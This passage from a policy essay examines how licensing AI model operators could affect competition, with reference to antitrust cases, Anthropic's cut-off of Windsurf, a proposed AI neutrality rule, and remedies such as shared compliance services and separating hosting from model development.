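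However, B would first have to persuade a host to take its model. If C must spend $50,000 testing each new set of weights, and B's model would bring in $30,000 a year, C will refuse. Popular models would find hosts easily, but specialised ones might disappear even if they were safe. The authority could prevent some of this by letting one test of a model count for all hosts, or by requiring only a short test when a developer makes small changes to a model.

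A start-up that keeps its weights secret must either obtain its own licence or hand its most valuable property to a licensed host that may be developing a competing product. The host would also learn who the start-up's customers are and what they ask. Licensing would make this worse by requiring the host to log that information. The rules should therefore forbid operators to use safety logs to develop or sell their own products, and should require inspectors to check who has opened the logs.

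Market power could move from developers to operators over time. Grogan thinks this is already happening because training a large model no longer gives a company a lasting advantage and the main continuing cost of AI is running it. He overstates how far open models have caught up, since they still trail the best closed models by several months. But if he is broadly right, a licence for operators would restrict entry into the more valuable part of the business.

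Concentration among hosts would also make the licence harder to enforce. If ten equal hosts share the market and the authority suspends one, the other nine need about 11% more capacity to replace it. If the suspended host has 40% of the market, the others need about 67% more, and they are unlikely to have that much idle. The authority might then hesitate to suspend the largest host however badly it behaved, and the host would know this. Keeping small hosts in business therefore has some value for safety too.

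### Safety as a reason to refuse a competitor

American antitrust law usually lets a company acting alone choose its customers and suppliers, although a monopolist has less freedom. If a large cloud provider refused to run a rival developer's model, the developer would have trouble proving that the refusal was illegal. A licence would give the provider a respectable reason to refuse. For instance, it could say that its safety review of the rival's model was unfinished, even though it had passed its own model in a week.

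The law is stricter when competitors agree to act together. Suppose three licensed hosts agree not to serve a cheap new open-weight model because they consider it unsafe. They may be sincere, but they have also kept out a product that would lower their prices. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard a similar defence from a society of professional engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

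A second Supreme Court case, from 1988, concerned a private safety code for electrical wiring. A proposal would have allowed wires to run through plastic tubes instead of steel ones. Steel producers, who said that plastic tubes were a fire hazard, recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting, where members rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390. The court held that the producers were not immune from antitrust law, even though many governments adopted the code as written. If operators help to write the tests for a licence, they will have the same opportunity to shut out competitors.

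An authority can keep most of the benefits of cooperation without this risk. Operators would send it facts about incidents, including the pooled reports that small hosts need, and it would pass on warnings. Each operator would then decide for itself whether to stop serving a model. If every host had to stop, the authority would issue an order and take responsibility for it. Operators would not need to agree on anything among themselves, and a developer that thought the order unfair would know whom to challenge.

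### The Windsurf case

The best-known refusal so far, Anthropic's decision to cut off Windsurf's access to some Claude models, did not involve a safety claim. Windsurf sold a coding assistant that relied heavily on Claude. By April 2025 it had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. Reports of a deal appeared in early May, and within a month Anthropic told Windsurf that its access would end in five days. Some frustrated customers left for competitors.

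A spokesperson said Anthropic was prioritizing lasting partnerships because its capacity was limited. Two days after the notice, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said it would be odd "for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan add that Anthropic had another motive, since it sold its own coding assistant, Claude Code. OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's leaders and use its technology, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf later offered more than 20 models, including Claude.

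Anthropic's reasons had some merit, since OpenAI might have learned from Windsurf's use of Claude and computing power was scarce. But five days is very little time for a company to replace its main supplier. In January 2026 Anthropic went further and restricted Claude access for a customer's customer, xAI, which had been using the model through Cursor, another coding company.

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, see a general problem in such cases. Nine out of ten companies in one 2025 group at the start-up programme Y Combinator were building products around AI, and nearly all of them depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Ramzanali and Wheeler also mention a possible conflict in the other direction, in which Cursor might favour xAI's models over others if it were bought by SpaceX, which owns xAI. SpaceX had signalled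 by mid-May 2026 that it would probably buy Cursor.

### The AI neutrality proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan would forbid model providers to discriminate unreasonably between customers in similar positions. The idea comes ultimately from common carriage, and more directly from net neutrality, the rule that an internet provider may not favour some websites' traffic over others'. Ramzanali and Rajan cite the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who warn that concentration in the market for AI models leads to "extractive prices", poor service and less innovation by companies that build on the models.

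Their sample statute adapts section 202 of the Communications Act. It covers prices, speed, rate limits, reliability and access to new versions, and it applies when a provider deals with its own subsidiaries or with companies it has invested in. A provider could still sell faster service at a higher price, but it would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service. It also could not:

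- bundle a model with a product that the model does not need
- favour its partners when computing power is scarce
- charge customers for switching models or using several at once
- use confidential information from a customer's app to compete with that app.

The text covers anyone who "offers" a foundation model, so it would bind C as well as A. It has no size threshold, so a small host with one medical model would have nearly the same duties as Google. Its definition of a foundation model is so broad that it could include an ordinary spam filter.

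The sample rule is presented as one that would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, but that is less clear than claimed. The rule protects "similarly situated" customers, and Anthropic could argue that a company about to join its chief competitor is not similarly situated. A legislator who wants to cover that case should state that ownership by a competitor is not a sufficient reason to refuse service.

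Ramzanali and Rajan make a more serious drafting error in their exception for fraud and security risks. Read literally, it means that nothing in the section requires a provider to protect against malicious activity or respond to security incidents. This removes a possible duty to act, but what the provider needs is permission to refuse service. The clause should say that nothing in the section prevents a provider from refusing service for these reasons, as long as it applies the same published criteria to its own products and partners. An operator licence could set those criteria.

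The main objection Ramzanali and Rajan address is that competition already disciplines the leading AI companies, because another company may soon have a better model. For example, OpenAI's share of API spending fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27%, by Menlo's figures. They reply that a market can have a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its customers for some months before the next one replaces it. This harm is plausible for a start-up that depends on the leader's model, since it might not survive even one bad month. They also argue that a temporary lead can become lasting control, but OpenAI's loss of share is evidence against this.

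Providers have other objections. They might invest less in capacity if they had to share it with competitors during a shortage. A competitor could also use its guaranteed access to train a cheaper model on the answers it receives, although a provider could ban all customers from doing this. Some regulators are also unconvinced. Ramzanali and Wheeler acknowledge that the European Commission recently decided against extending the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services.

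### Remedies for a licensing law

A licensing law could include its own protections for competition instead of waiting for a general neutrality rule. These protections address different problems, so a drafter would probably need several.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter conditions for small operators | Fixed costs | A small host can serve a very dangerous model |
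| Shared compliance services | Fixed costs and a lack of specialists | Many hosts may miss the same fault |
| Deadlines for decisions | Delay, which hurts newcomers most | An understaffed authority may rush |
| Equal-access duties | Refusals and worse service for competitors | Disputes over which refusals are justified |
| Separating hosting from development | Conflicts of interest | Loses the developer's knowledge and puts weights in more hands |

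Lighter conditions for small hosts should mean less paperwork and lower fees, but these hosts should still have to protect weights and be able to shut a model down. A thief can steal the same file from a host with ten customers as from one with ten million. The conditions should also increase gradually with size. If all of them began at 100 billion tokens a day, a host at 95 billion would have a reason to stop growing or split in two.

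Small hosts could also buy compliance services together. Suppose $4 million of the $5 million pays for work they can share, such as identity checks, monitoring software and tests of popular models. If twenty hosts split that bill equally, each would pay $200,000 plus $1 million for its own staff, or 6% of the small host's revenue instead of 25%. The supplier should be independent of the large clouds, which would otherwise learn a lot about their smaller competitors. The authority should test the shared monitor especially thoroughly, because a fault in it would affect all twenty hosts at once.

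Waiting for a licence can cost a newcomer more than complying with the rules. A start-up that spends $1 million a month and waits nine months for its licence has spent $9 million before its first sale. A deadline for licensing decisions helps only if the authority has enough staff to meet it. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees so that it could hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to target times for its reviews. The usual target for a new drug is now ten months after the agency accepts the application for review, and a small company can have the fee for its first application waived. An AI authority could adopt similar fees and waivers and set a shorter target. If it missed the deadline, it could let the applicant begin with a limited service, perhaps for verified businesses only and without tools that act on other computers. It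 should not have to approve a dangerous model automatically because a review is late.

Operators above a certain size should have to give equal access to both customers who want a model and developers who want a host. A large cloud provider that refused to serve a developer's model would have to give the developer its reasons within a fixed time. If the reason was safety, the developer could ask the authority to test the model under the same conditions as the provider's own models. Using safety as a pretext would then be much riskier, because a neutral test could expose it.

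The most drastic remedy, separation, would forbid a company to host models if it also develops them or invests in their developers. This would remove the conflict of interest at Amazon, and an independent host would have less reason to hide a model's faults. But Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer serve their own models, so they would have to give copies of their weights to other companies, and the weights could then be stolen from more places. They would also lose direct access to the traffic that helps them find and repair misaligned behaviour.

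A milder rule would keep each company whole but separate its hosting work from its model business. The hosting division would keep its own logs and could share them with people who build or sell competing products only to report a fault. The staff who decide whether to admit a competitor's model would not answer to the head of the company's own model business. Inspectors can check compliance only by looking at who opened which files and who overruled whom, and employees may still find ways around the rules. For the largest cloud companies, though, this is a better place to start than a forced break-up, and the authority could ask the legislature for full separation if the internal barriers failed.
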